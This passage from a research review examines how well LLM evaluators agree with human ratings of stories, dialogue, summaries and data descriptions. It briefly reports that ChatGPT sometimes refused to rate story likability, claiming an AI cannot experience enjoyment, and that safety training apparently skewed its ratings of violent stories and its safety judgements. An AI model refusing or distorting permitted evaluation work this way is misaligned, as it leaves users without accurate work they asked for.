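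Perplexity reached 0.324 even though it doesn't measure whether a plot is any good, so the raters were probably responding in part to fluency. That makes perplexity a better baseline than ROUGE. ChatGPT leads perplexity by 0.18 and ROUGE-1 by 0.49.

With stories, word overlap can favor the worse of two continuations. Suppose Ana finds a key in her late father's coat, and in the reference story she uses it to open a safe full of letters. A story in which she returns the key to a stranger could be just as good, but it would share few words with the reference beyond those in the opening, so it would score much lower than a dull story about a safe and some letters.

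Adding a reference didn't help ChatGPT much either, lowering three of its four correlations and barely changing the fourth. The prompt includes the human-written story without explaining how to use it, so the model may have treated any difference from it as a fault.

### Three teachers and four models

Chiang and Lee asked whether models, like English teachers, would rate human-written stories higher than machine-written ones. They submitted their paper to a conference on 13 January 2023, before GPTScore or GEMBA appeared.

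The stories came from WritingPrompts, a collection of short prompts and the stories Reddit users wrote in response. Chiang and Lee trained GPT-2 on part of the collection, then had it write stories for 200 other prompts. They hired three certified English teachers to rate these and the 200 human-written stories for the same prompts. They avoided crowd workers because Karpinska and colleagues had found in 2021 that workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk could not tell GPT-2's stories from human ones, while teachers clearly preferred the human ones.

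The teachers rated each story from 1 to 5 on how grammatical it was, how well its sentences fitted together, how enjoyable it was, and how relevant it was to the prompt. Four models did the same task: T0, an open model trained to follow instructions, and OpenAI's Curie, Davinci-003 and ChatGPT. Each model answered each question three times, except ChatGPT, which answered once because its website limited queries.

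In each cell below, the first figure is the average for human-written stories and the second is the average for GPT-2's stories:

| Rater | Grammaticality | Cohesiveness | Likability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 3.76 / 3.56 | 4.29 / 3.19 | 3.78 / 2.59 | 3.35 / 2.38 |
| T0 | 2.55 / 2.44 | 2.98 / 3.02 | 3.18 / 3.00 | 2.93 / 2.82 |
| Curie | 3.19 / 3.23 | 2.82 / 2.82 | 2.85 / 2.86 | 3.06 / 3.01 |
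| Davinci-003 | 4.22 / 4.07 | 4.54 / 4.26 | 3.99 / 3.84 | 4.40 / 4.02 |
| ChatGPT | 3.83 / 2.98 | 3.55 / 2.48 | 2.44 / 1.59 | 3.29 / 2.02 |

Neither T0 nor Curie clearly preferred the human stories. T0's ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.5, slightly more than if it had picked numbers from 1 to 5 at random. Curie gave almost everything a 3, and its ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.4.

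Davinci-003 and ChatGPT preferred the human stories on all four attributes, and the differences were statistically significant. Davinci-003's preference was slight. For grammaticality, it rated the human stories 4.22 and GPT-2's 4.07. Its average gap over the four attributes was 0.24 points, compared with 0.87 for the teachers and 1.01 for ChatGPT, partly because it used only a narrow part of the scale. Relative to the spread of the ratings, its gap for grammaticality was about twice the teachers', but its other three gaps were smaller than theirs.

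The raters also used the scale so differently that their scores are not interchangeable. Davinci-003 gave GPT-2's stories a higher average for likability than the teachers gave the human-written stories. ChatGPT gave the human-written stories a lower average than the teachers gave GPT-2's. A rule such as "keep every story that scores at least 3" would therefore have very different effects with these two models, even though both rate the same group of stories higher.

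ChatGPT sometimes replied that it could not rate likability because, as an AI, it could not experience enjoyment. Chiang and Lee regenerated the answer until it contained a number. They also noticed that ChatGPT gave low likability ratings to violent or impolite stories, and they suspect that its safety training is the cause. A user who wants to evaluate crime fiction would need to check for this.

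Telling two groups of 200 stories apart is a fairly easy test, because mistakes on single stories tend to cancel out in the averages. Davinci-003's ratings of individual stories agreed only weakly with the teachers' ratings for most attributes.

Chiang and Lee's second task used news headlines that three programs had altered to make a classifier misread their topic. The programs replace words with supposed synonyms, and the result is often unnatural. ChatGPT and the teachers rated how fluent the headlines were and how well they preserved the original meaning:

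| Headlines | Fluency, teachers | Fluency, ChatGPT | Meaning, teachers | Meaning, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.55 | 4.32 | – | 5.00 |
| Altered by BAE | 3.01 | 3.71 | 3.02 | 3.71 |
| Altered by PWWS | 2.16 | 2.42 | 1.85 | 2.49 |
| Altered by Textfooler | 2.17 | 2.12 | 1.88 | 2.06 |

The 5.00 comes from a check in which ChatGPT compared headlines with identical copies. ChatGPT and the teachers both rated the originals the most fluent and BAE the least damaging program. ChatGPT rated most of the altered headlines higher than the teachers did, particularly BAE's.

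### Literary quality in 2026

The machine-written stories in both tests came from models much weaker than ChatGPT, and their faults were often easy to see. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *SAGE*, tried to measure literary quality, a harder task, in published fiction and more recent machine-written stories. They used 100 short stories, of which 50 were classics by authors such as Chekhov and Woolf, 30 came from commercial genre magazines, and 20 were written by versions of the open models Mistral, Gemma and Llama. GPT-5-mini scored each story from 1 to 5 on its treatment of culture, emotion and philosophical questions, and reviewed its scores over five rounds.

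The classics averaged 4.02, the magazine stories 3.85 and the machine-written stories 2.83. The machine-written stories came closest to the classics on emotion (3.36 against 4.15) and were much further behind on culture (2.55 against 3.96) and philosophy (2.59 against 3.95). The evaluator's scores for the classics and the magazine stories showed no statistically significant difference on any of the three qualities.

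A second evaluator agreed with the first more than 94% of the time, so Wang and Zhou describe the scores as highly reliable. The second evaluator was also a language model, so this agreement measures consistency rather than accuracy. Claude Sonnet scored 30 of the stories about half a point lower on average than GPT-5-mini did, and the two models' scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.775.

The only comparison with critics covers 15 pairs of stories with established reputations, and the scores put 13 in the expected order. Both exceptions concerned culture. In these, the Chinese modernist Lu Xun scored below two American authors, Raymond Carver and Robert Chambers. Wang and Zhou defend this as a possible reading, but it could also reflect a bias towards American fiction.

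In half of the evaluations, GPT-5-mini received only the text of the story, and in the other half only the title and author. The average scores in the two conditions differed by at most 0.05 points overall and 0.09 within any of the three groups. Wang and Zhou present this as evidence of robustness, but it raises more doubt.

The model may have known the classics by reputation, but that cannot explain why it gave machine-written stories it had not read almost the same average score as those it had. Their titles carry no literary information. The author label may have revealed that a machine wrote them, or the model may give a middling score to anything unfamiliar. Either way, the low average for machine-written stories is weak evidence about their quality until human critics have rated the same texts.

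### Dialogue

Liu and colleagues tested G-Eval on Topical-Chat, a set of responses from conversations in which the speaker can draw on background facts. People rated the responses for naturalness, coherence, engagingness and groundedness (whether the response uses those facts). G-Eval's average Spearman correlation with these ratings was 0.588 when it used GPT-4 and 0.585 when it used GPT-3.5. Liu and colleagues report 0.417 for UniEval, the trained evaluator that had been G-Eval's closest competitor on summaries.

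That would be a huge lead, but the UniEval figure is doubtful. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation*, the paper that introduced UniEval, report an average of 0.577 on the same data:

| Evaluator | Naturalness | Coherence | Engagingness | Groundedness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniEval, in the G-Eval paper | 0.330 | 0.455 | 0.430 | 0.453 | 0.417 |
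| UniEval, in its own paper | 0.514 | 0.613 | 0.605 | 0.575 | 0.577 |
| G-Eval with GPT-3.5 | 0.539 | 0.544 | 0.691 | 0.567 | 0.585 |
| G-Eval with GPT-4 | 0.565 | 0.605 | 0.631 | 0.551 | 0.588 |

The caption of the G-Eval paper's table lists Spearman and Kendall correlations, but the column headings are the symbols for Pearson and Spearman. The table's two averages for UniEval, 0.552 and 0.417, are in about the usual ratio of a Spearman to a Kendall correlation, so the 0.417 may be a Kendall's tau in a column of Spearman figures.

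Other papers support the higher figure. *DecompEval* (2023) repeats UniEval's original results for each dimension, and *Evaluate What You Can't Evaluate* (2023) reports that ChatGPT and UniEval did about equally well on Topical-Chat.

G-Eval's real lead was therefore probably about 0.01. That does not show that G-Eval was better, but it is impressive that a general model with a prompt could match an evaluator trained specifically to judge dialogue.

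GPT-3.5 also did as well as GPT-4 on this benchmark, unlike on summaries. Liu and colleagues conclude that the benchmark is relatively easy for G-Eval. However, a correlation of 0.59 leaves plenty of disagreement with the human ratings, and noise in those ratings may have limited the correlation for both models.

Results from likelihood scoring varied much more. Fu and colleagues tested five GPT-3 models on FED, where people rated single chatbot responses on eight dimensions and whole conversations on ten. The older Davinci-001 had average correlations with these ratings of 0.383 for responses and 0.543 for conversations, compared with 0.256 and 0.398 for DynaEval, an evaluator built for dialogue. But Davinci-003, a model of the same size tuned on human feedback, reached only 0.328 and 0.135. Its scores for whole conversations correlated negatively with the ratings for diversity and inquisitiveness.

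This is the same Davinci-003 that, like the teachers, rated human-written stories higher. One possible explanation is that feedback training made the model's probabilities reflect the kind of answer it would produce, which hurts likelihood scoring but not its ability to answer a question about quality.

### Several dimensions in one call

G-Eval and GPTScore evaluate each dimension separately, which becomes expensive when a dataset has ten of them. *LLM-Eval* (Lin and Chen, 2023) gets all the scores in a single call. Its prompt contains a template with a field for each dimension, such as content, grammar, relevance and appropriateness, followed by the conversation and the response. The model fills in each field with a number from 0 to 5 or from 0 to 100.

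The paper's worked example shows that individual scores can be odd. One speaker warns the other not to give a cat too much cream, and the other replies that it only gets a little as a treat. The reply answers the warning directly, but its relevance score is 2.0 out of 5, the lowest of the four scores.

The method did well on average. Lin and Chen mainly used Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model, and tested it on a wide range of dialogue data. The table shows the Spearman correlations with an overall human rating, using the 0 to 5 scale and no reference. The right-hand column gives the best older evaluator they compared on each dataset:

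| Dataset | LLM-Eval | Best older evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Topical-Chat | 0.583 | 0.423 (USR) |
| PersonaChat | 0.480 | 0.523 (USL-H) |
| ConvAI2 | 0.596 | 0.571 (GRADE) |
| DailyDialog, relevance | 0.322 | 0.363 (DEB) |
| EmpatheticDialogues | 0.414 | 0.395 (DEB) |
| DSTC6 | 0.411 | 0.337 (BERTScore) |
| DailyDialog, engagement | 0.713 | 0.699 (USL-H) |
| FED, single responses | 0.509 | 0.323 (DynaEval) |
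| FED, whole conversations | 0.714 | 0.547 (DynaEval) |
| DSTC9, whole conversations | 0.165 | 0.140 (FlowScore) |

LLM-Eval came first on eight of the ten, though four of its leads were under 0.03. Its main advantage is that it was never far behind. USR was the best older evaluator on Topical-Chat but had a correlation of only 0.057 on the DailyDialog relevance ratings. A developer with new data would not know in advance which older evaluator to choose.

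(Lin and Chen also list GPTScore's FED results, 0.383 and 0.543, below their own. The comparison is not a fair one, because GPTScore's figures are averages over many dimensions and theirs are for the overall rating alone.)

The same model, with a very similar prompt, had reached 0.714 on the whole conversations in FED, so its low score on DSTC9 shows that a good result on one set of conversations doesn't guarantee a good result on another. None of the older evaluators in the comparison did better on DSTC9, so the dataset's ratings may be unusually noisy or its systems unusually close in quality.

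Adding a reference had mixed effects. On the 0 to 5 scale, it raised the correlation on DSTC6 from 0.411 to 0.455 but lowered it on ConvAI2 from 0.596 to 0.438. Results were also mixed on the adversarial dialogue data in *Evaluate What You Can't Evaluate*, where BLEU-4's Pearson correlation was on average 12 percentage points higher than a ChatGPT evaluator's in one comparison and 28 points lower in another.

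### Personalized dialogue in 2026

A personalized chatbot has to reply sensibly and stay in character. *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* (Zhang and Traum, 2026) re-examined LAPDOG, a system that looks up short stories to add detail to a character. Its developers had reported improvements in BLEU, ROUGE and a similar overlap measure.

Zhang and Traum show why such gains may mean little. If the reference is "Yes, I love going to Disney World every year", a reply that changes "Yes" to "No" contradicts itself but still gets a BLEU score of 89 out of 100.

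They took 20 conversations and collected three replies to each, one from LAPDOG, one from a simpler system and one from a person. Two people, one of them Traum, rated the replies from 1 to 5, as did two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. All four evaluators gave the human replies the highest average rating. None found LAPDOG better than the simpler system, although the differences between the two were too small to be significant.

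The models' ratings agreed with the two people's ratings about as well as the people's ratings agreed with each other, and far better than the overlap metric BLEU did. The average Pearson correlation between the two people was 0.44. Correlations between a person and a model averaged 0.43 across the four pairings, ranging from 0.29 to 0.54. BLEU's correlations with the two people were 0.15 and 0.02.

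Zhang and Traum call the agreement very high, but 0.44 is moderate. Each correlation was also computed from only 20 replies per system before averaging, and with 20 items, a correlation of 0.44 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.74. The study is too small to show that the models were as good as the human raters.

The human raters also agreed less on better replies. Their ratings correlated at 0.60 for LAPDOG's replies, 0.49 for the simpler system's and 0.22 for the human-written ones. If this holds in larger samples, better chatbots will be harder to evaluate, because human raters will agree less on the ratings a model is supposed to match. LAPDOG and the simpler system are based on T5, which is much older than the two reasoning models, so the study doesn't test how well strong evaluators judge replies from equally strong chatbots.

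### Descriptions of data

Data-to-text generation gives a system much less freedom, since the description should include the facts in a record and no others. Wang and colleagues used BAGEL, a dataset from 2010. It covers descriptions of places such as restaurants, with the names replaced by letters, as in "X is a cafe restaurant". People rated how informative and natural each description was, as well as its overall quality. These are the dataset-level Spearman correlations:

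| Evaluator | Informativeness | Naturalness | Quality | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.092 | 0.265 | 0.235 | 0.197 |
| PRISM | 0.255 | 0.301 | 0.308 | 0.288 |
| BARTScore, tuned on news summaries and paraphrases | 0.240 | 0.335 | 0.343 | 0.306 |
| ChatGPT, 0 to 100, with a reference | 0.247 | 0.305 | 0.269 | 0.274 |
| ChatGPT, stars, with a reference | 0.266 | 0.293 | 0.276 | 0.278 |
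| ChatGPT, 0 to 100 | – | 0.243 | 0.310 | – |
| ChatGPT, stars | – | 0.316 | 0.307 | – |

ChatGPT was competitive but not the best, and none of the evaluators did well. ChatGPT judged overall quality slightly better without a reference than with one, but still worse than the tuned BARTScore.

The table has gaps because BAGEL defines informativeness as whether the description contains all the information in the reference. An evaluator that cannot see the reference cannot judge this. For example, if the reference is "X is a cheap French restaurant near the river" and the output is "X is a French restaurant", an evaluator that sees only the output cannot tell that the price and location are missing.

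A developer could instead define informativeness as the share of the facts in the record that the description includes. An LLM evaluator could then judge it without a reference, and a description wouldn't be penalized for omitting something that only the reference writer chose to add.

Likelihood scoring gave somewhat higher correlations. Fu and colleagues tested 19 models with an instruction, and the average correlations on BAGEL were 0.406 for informativeness, 0.298 for naturalness and 0.376 for fluency. These are sample-level results, so they don't show that GPTScore was better than ChatGPT.

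On SFRES, another set of restaurant descriptions, the GPTScore averages were only 0.247 for informativeness and 0.317 for naturalness. Zhong and colleagues got similar results, 0.225 and 0.333, with a version of UniEval trained only on summaries. The two methods work very differently, so the low figures may be partly due to the data. Short descriptions of the same few facts can differ by only a few words, which gives human raters little reason to score them differently.

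## Which qualities of a text can the scores be trusted on?

LLM scores match human ratings best on overall quality. LLM evaluators also detect obvious grammatical mistakes and major contradictions of the source. Their scores are less dependable on coherence and omissions, and the results for how engaging a text is conflict badly. When a model is prompted to score one quality, other qualities often affect the score, so a good correlation for fluency, for example, does not prove that the score measures fluency.

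### Early results by dimension

G-Eval's results and Chiang and Lee's story ratings give an early picture of which qualities were easier to judge. Each row runs from the highest correlation to the lowest:

| Evaluator and texts | Coefficient | Highest | Second | Third | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Eval with GPT-4, SummEval | Spearman's rho | Coherence 0.582 | Relevance 0.547 | Consistency 0.507 | Fluency 0.455 |
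| G-Eval with GPT-4, Topical-Chat | Spearman's rho | Engagingness 0.631 | Coherence 0.605 | Naturalness 0.565 | Groundedness 0.551 |
| Davinci-003, human-written stories | Kendall's tau | Relevance 0.38 | Likability 0.19 | Cohesiveness 0.18 | Grammaticality 0.14 |
| Davinci-003, GPT-2's stories | Kendall's tau | Relevance 0.43 | Likability 0.22 | Cohesiveness 0.14 | Grammaticality 0.12 |

Rho and tau can't be compared directly because tau is usually smaller on the same data. Liu and colleagues report a rho of 0.455 for fluency on SummEval but a tau of 0.378, which is about the same as Davinci-003's tau for relevance in human-written stories. The order within each row is more informative, but it changes with the model and the method.

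With GPT-3.5, G-Eval's correlation with human ratings on SummEval was highest for coherence (0.440), nearly as high for fluency (0.424) and lowest for relevance (0.385). *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on SummEval with a prompt that asked for an analysis before the rating. In that test, coherence had the lowest Pearson correlation with the human ratings, at 0.572, compared with 0.588 for relevance, 0.617 for fluency and 0.752 for consistency.

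The choice of coefficient may explain part of this reversal. Because Pearson's correlation is sensitive to outliers, an evaluator can get a high Pearson correlation on consistency by giving very low scores to the few summaries with serious errors. Its Spearman's rho will be lower if it also gives slightly different scores to the many summaries that people rated the same.

### What a low correlation can mean

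A low correlation can result from a vague definition of the quality rather than poor judgment by the model. Chiang and Lee suspect this happened with grammaticality. They asked how grammatically correct each story was but didn't explain what counts as an error. ChatGPT counted punctuation mistakes, while one of the teachers objected that punctuation is not part of grammar. Relevance was more straightforward because it mainly required checking whether the story followed its prompt.

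G-Eval's results for fluency also suggest that guidance matters. The evaluation steps that GPT-4 generated raised its correlation for fluency from 0.403 to 0.455, but added less than 0.02 for each of the other three qualities.

Correlations also fall when the texts hardly differ in the quality. Suppose that people rate two sets of five texts from 0 to 10, and that an evaluator makes the same errors on both sets (−1, +2, 0, −2 and +1):

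| | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Text 4 | Text 5 | Pearson's r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied texts, human score | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | |
| Varied texts, evaluator score | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0.89 |
| Similar texts, human score | 6 | 6.5 | 7 | 7.5 | 8 | |
| Similar texts, evaluator score | 5 | 8.5 | 7 | 5.5 | 9 | 0.45 |

The correlation halves even though the evaluator is no less accurate. If its errors are unrelated to the human scores, as they are here, then

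$$r = \frac{\sigma_z}{\sqrt{\sigma_z^2 + \sigma_e^2}}$$

where σ_z is the standard deviation of the human scores and σ_e is that of the errors. In the example, σ_e is 1.41 for both sets, while σ_z falls from 2.83 to 0.71.

This fits part of the SummEval results. The experts' ratings have far fewer ties for coherence than for fluency, and BARTScore, UniEval and both versions of G-Eval all had higher correlations for coherence. But a narrow spread is not the only cause, because the consistency ratings have even more ties than the fluency ratings, and G-Eval with GPT-4 still correlated better with them than with the fluency ratings.

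The evaluator's own scores can also be too close together. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), 12 models rated each response ten times. The ratings bunched near the top of the scale, and at least one in five ratings differed from the model's most frequent rating of the same response. When most scores are nearly the same, small inconsistencies can change how the texts rank.

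Another possible cause is disagreement among the human raters. Chiang and Lee also calculated how well pairs of teachers agreed, which gives a standard for judging Davinci-003. In each cell, the first tau is for human-written stories and the second is for GPT-2's stories:

| | Two teachers | Davinci-003 and the teachers' average |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.38 / 0.41 | 0.38 / 0.43 |
| Cohesiveness | 0.26 / 0.18 | 0.18 / 0.14 |
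| Grammaticality | 0.25 / 0.15 | 0.14 / 0.12 |
| Likability | 0.09 / 0.12 | 0.19 / 0.22 |

The teachers disagreed so much about likability that no evaluator could have agreed closely with all of them. But on grammaticality and cohesiveness, Davinci-003 agreed with the teachers less than they agreed with one another, so disagreement among the teachers does not fully explain the model's low agreement with them.

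The comparison favors Davinci-003, because the average of three teachers' ratings is less noisy than one teacher's. For Pearson correlations, a standard correction for this would lower the model's figures by about 20% to 40%. If tau behaves similarly, Davinci-003 was somewhat worse than a teacher on relevance and about as good as one on likability.

The teachers' agreement on relevance also depends on the measure. Tau was higher for relevance than for any other quality, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.05 on the human-written stories. The teachers ranked the stories in a similar order but gave them different scores, probably because some were stricter than others.

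### Confusion between qualities

An evaluator's scores for a quality can correlate respectably with human ratings even if the evaluator isn't measuring that quality. Suppose its coherence scores correlate at 0.6 with human coherence ratings, which in turn correlate at 0.7 with human fluency ratings. If the evaluator repeats its coherence scores when prompted to rate fluency, those scores should correlate with the human fluency ratings at about 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, as long as its errors are unrelated to fluency. G-Eval's correlation for fluency on SummEval was close to that, at 0.455.

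Hu and colleagues found signs on SummEval that the models confuse one quality with another. GPT-3.5's scores for one quality sometimes agreed better with human ratings of a different quality than with ratings of the same one. Its scores for the four qualities also correlated with one another much more than the human ratings did. When the prompt asked about fluency, the model's written analysis also discussed other qualities. GPT-4's scores agreed with human ratings better than GPT-3.5's did, but GPT-4 seemed to confuse the qualities even more.

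*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) describes this as a problem of discriminant validity, the requirement that a measure of one quality should not respond to a different one. Human raters have a similar problem, the halo effect, in which a general impression influences their ratings of particular qualities. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites research on the halo effect as a reason to have LLM judges rate one criterion at a time.

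*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured the halo effect in 12 models that graded 977 Brazilian student essays on five skills. After removing the effects of essay quality and grader strictness, the study tested whether the remaining errors on the five skills rose and fell together. Their average correlation was 0.26, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49 across models.

An initial comparison with human graders of other essays suggested that the halo effect might be stronger in the models. But when Sunkavalli compared models and trained graders on the same skills in the same two sets of English essays, the effect was weaker in the models. The models' median was 0.19 on the first set, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for its two human graders, and 0.37 on the second, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. Sunkavalli considers the question open because these values depend heavily on how the statistic is computed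 and the same-essay comparison was not part of the original plan.

The study supports asking about each quality separately. Among the six cheaper models, a separate call for each skill reduced the median halo from 0.31 to 0.16. LLM-Eval's single call may therefore save money but produce less distinct scores. Separate calls do not remove the problem entirely, since Hu and colleagues found confusion even with prompts that asked about one quality at a time.

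### Damaging one quality on purpose

Real texts that are good in one quality tend to be good in others, so correlations alone cannot show which quality a model is judging. Hu and colleagues therefore took good texts, damaged one quality at a time, and recorded which scores fell.

The researchers used 1,000 summaries, paraphrases and descriptions of data, most of which GPT-4 had written or improved. GPT-3.5 generally gave these texts close to 5 out of 5. The researchers then made 18 damaged versions of each text, mostly with GPT-4, and had the evaluators score every version on 11 qualities. For a sample of the texts, 40 people judged which qualities each kind of damage should affect. When these people were given detailed definitions, their judgements matched the researchers' expectations 94.4% of the time.

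One of the original summaries says that Josh wants a tablet but doesn't know which brand to choose, that Brian prefers other brands to Apple, and that Josh will call him after work. The researchers damaged its coherence by reversing the order of the sentences, so that the call comes before the reason for it. They introduced conflicting facts by changing Brian's advice to say that Apple is the best brand and that Josh should avoid Samsung.

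The table shows how far GPT-3.5's average scores fell for five kinds of damage:

| Damage | Intended target | Fluency | Coherence | Grammaticality | Informativeness | Non-contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted word order | Fluency | 1.30 | 0.66 | 1.48 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Spelling mistakes | Grammaticality | 3.27 | 1.16 | 3.65 | 0.61 | 1.22 |
| Reordered sentences | Coherence | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
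| Deleted sentence | Informativeness | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Conflicting facts | Non-contradiction | 2.80 | 2.91 | 2.78 | 2.52 | 3.68 |

Some of this overlap is correct. Hu and colleagues' definition of fluency includes grammar, for example, so spelling mistakes should lower both scores. But conflicting facts lowered the fluency score more than twice as much as inverted word order did, even though sentences with false information can be fluent. Conflicting facts also lowered coherence by 2.91 points, while reordering the sentences lowered it by only 0.15.

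GPT-3.5 also barely penalized missing content. Deleting a sentence lowered the informativeness score by just 0.11 points, which fits the poor results of LLM evaluators on RealSumm and RoSE, the datasets based on content units. The penalty for a contradiction could be small too. Negating the statement that Josh will call Brian lowered the non-contradiction score by only 0.61.

The large drop for spelling mistakes suggests that davinci-003, which is from the same generation of models as GPT-3.5, could probably recognize obvious mistakes. Its low correlation for grammaticality in Chiang and Lee's results may have more to do with unclear instructions or small differences between the stories than with an inability to recognize mistakes.

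GPT-4 detected the intended damage better than GPT-3.5 did, but it also lowered unrelated scores more, especially after grammatical errors and contradictions. Prometheus, an open model trained to evaluate text, was the worst both at detecting the damage and at leaving unrelated scores unchanged. The human annotators, like GPT-3.5, missed repetition when judging fluency, even though the definition of fluency mentioned it.

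Hu and colleagues tried to fix this by telling the models to use only the given criterion, having them list the relevant errors before scoring, and having them check their own evaluations. None of these changes brought a large, general improvement. The models remained sensitive to grammar and contradictions even when the prompt left the criterion blank, so they may judge texts this way by default.

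These results make G-Eval's high correlation for coherence on SummEval weaker evidence that it can judge coherence. The least coherent summaries probably had other faults as well, so an evaluator that judged general quality would seem to judge coherence well. It could still give a high coherence score to a text whose only fault is the order of its sentences.

Evaluators tested in 2026 have narrower weaknesses. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that a valid judge should ignore edits that leave the tested quality unchanged and respond to small edits that alter it. They tested seven judges on exaggerated claims. Some edits made a claim cover more cases, as when "some patients improved" becomes "all patients improved". Others made it more certain, as when "may reduce pain" becomes "reduces pain". All seven judges were more sensitive to the wider claims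 than to the more certain ones. An evaluator of factual accuracy could therefore catch a claim that is too broad but miss one that is too certain.

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reports that LLM judges in medical applications also confuse good presentation with sound content. In studies of diagnosis coding, the judges misclassified chronic and newly inferred diagnoses, among other errors, and so overstated how well the tested models performed.

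### JUDGE-BENCH

*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 models with human raters on 20 datasets, together called JUDGE-BENCH. The models received the raters' original instructions where these were available. On datasets with graded ratings, GPT-4o had the highest average Spearman correlation with the human ratings, at 0.50, but its correlations on individual datasets ranged from 0.17 to 0.82.

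The results also varied between qualities. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 did best on acceptability (how plausible a reply is in a conversation) and verbosity (whether a recipe avoids unnecessary repetition). GPT-4o's correlations were 0.69 and 0.66 on the two acceptability datasets and averaged 0.78 across six qualities of recipes, including verbosity, though there were only 52 recipes. Two open models from the Mixtral family did best on coherence and consistency. Bavaresco and colleagues therefore question the common practice of using a single model to judge every quality.

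Mixtral leads on consistency partly because invalid answers were replaced with random ratings. The consistency ratings all came from SummEval, where about 13% of GPT-4o's answers were invalid. GPT-4o's correlations on that dataset averaged 0.35 across the four qualities. Without the random ratings, the average would probably be about 0.40, still well below the larger Mixtral model's 0.54.

On NewsRoom, GPT-4o's correlations averaged 0.59 and hardly differed across the four qualities (standard deviation 0.02). GPT-4o may have judged all four equally well, but the same pattern would appear if the model and the human raters were both responding mainly to overall quality.

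In JUDGE-BENCH, all the models had low correlations for engagingness, which conflicts with G-Eval's results. JUDGE-BENCH's engagingness ratings come from PersonaChat and Topical-Chat, and G-Eval's highest correlation on Topical-Chat was for engagingness. GPT-4o's correlations for the graded qualities of Topical-Chat averaged 0.26 in JUDGE-BENCH, while G-Eval's averaged 0.588 using GPT-4.

G-Eval averaged 20 sampled answers, while JUDGE-BENCH used one answer at temperature 0. JUDGE-BENCH lists only 60 items for Topical-Chat, so its figures are imprecise. The human raters also hardly agreed, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.08. It is unclear how much each of these factors contributed to the conflicting results. Until someone resolves the conflict, a high score for engagingness is weak evidence that readers will find a text interesting.

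The worst results were for safety. On DICES, a dataset of chatbot replies that people rated for safety, GPT-4o's agreement with people was below chance, with Cohen's kappa between −0.20 and −0.24 on the three sets of ratings. The models tended to answer "unsafe" or "unsure" rather than "safe". Bavaresco and colleagues attribute such results partly to the models' safety restrictions.

### Overall quality and finer judgements

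In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) used LLMs to analyze 14,171 conference papers published between 2020 and 2025 and identify those that compared LLM evaluators with people. The LLMs missed many of the correlations in these papers, mostly because tables were lost when the files were converted to text. To compare individual qualities, the researchers therefore relied on numbers that people had collected from 70 papers.

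LLM evaluators' scores had moderately high median correlations with human scores for overall quality. For fluency and coherence, the median correlations were near or below 0.4, and results differed widely between studies. LLM evaluators and people also agreed poorly on whether a text was useful for its intended task.

We would expect this if evaluators respond mainly to overall quality, but there are other possible reasons. The 70 papers cover different tasks, models and texts, and they do not all use the same measure of agreement. A study of overall quality may include texts that differ more than those in a study of fluency, which would raise its correlation. Comparing the qualities on the same texts, with the same raters, would be a better test.

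Yang and colleagues report a median agreement near 0.4 on finer qualities such as fluency, only slightly below G-Eval's 0.455 for fluency on SummEval in 2023. Their claim that agreement "collapses" on these qualities is therefore too strong. The comparison suggests that the many evaluators researchers used up to 2025 were, on average, no better at judging fluency than the best early method was on that dataset.

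Relevance has better support than coherence. It ranked first in both sets of stories and second on SummEval with G-Eval. However, GPT-3.5 failed to detect deleted sentences, so relevance scores warrant caution when a summary must cover everything important. In the faithfulness studies described earlier, results for factual consistency depended heavily on the dataset and on how closely the summaries followed the source's wording.

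The evidence on coherence conflicts the most. On SummEval, G-Eval's scores correlated with human ratings better for coherence than for any other quality, but the median correlation for coherence in the meta-analysis is low, and GPT-3.5's coherence scores hardly changed when sentences were put in the wrong order. Developers who need to measure coherence can run a small version of Hu and colleagues' test on their own evaluator. They can reorder the sentences in some good texts and check whether the coherence score falls more than the other scores.

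## How much do the scores depend on the prompt?

A new prompt seldom changes which of two clearly different groups of texts gets the higher average score, but it can change the correlation between scores and human ratings of individual texts by 0.1 or more. This difference explains most of an apparent conflict between two studies from early 2023.

### Sensitive or stable?

Wang and colleagues describe ChatGPT as sensitive to the prompt. But Chiang and Lee, who had models and English teachers rate the same stories, found that changing the instructions made little difference.

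Wang and colleagues measured how well the scores from their four prompts (0 to 100 or stars, with or without a reference) correlated with human ratings. The choice of prompt hardly mattered on SummEval, but the correlations ranged from 0.439 to 0.504 on NewsRoom and from 0.411 to 0.507 on stories. At the default temperature they used, the model can return different scores for the same prompt, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

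Chiang and Lee made smaller changes and measured something else. They told Davinci-003 that it was a human worker hired to rate the stories, or asked it to explain its decision as well. They also lowered the temperature in steps from 1 to 0. Then they looked at the average ratings, none of which moved by more than a quarter of a point. The table shows by how many points the human-written stories led GPT-2's:

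| Setting | Grammaticality | Cohesiveness | Likability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, temperature 1 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| "Human worker" added | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Explanation requested | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Temperature 0 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.40 |

The human-written stories scored higher in every setting, but their lead in grammaticality varied from 0.08 to 0.28 points.

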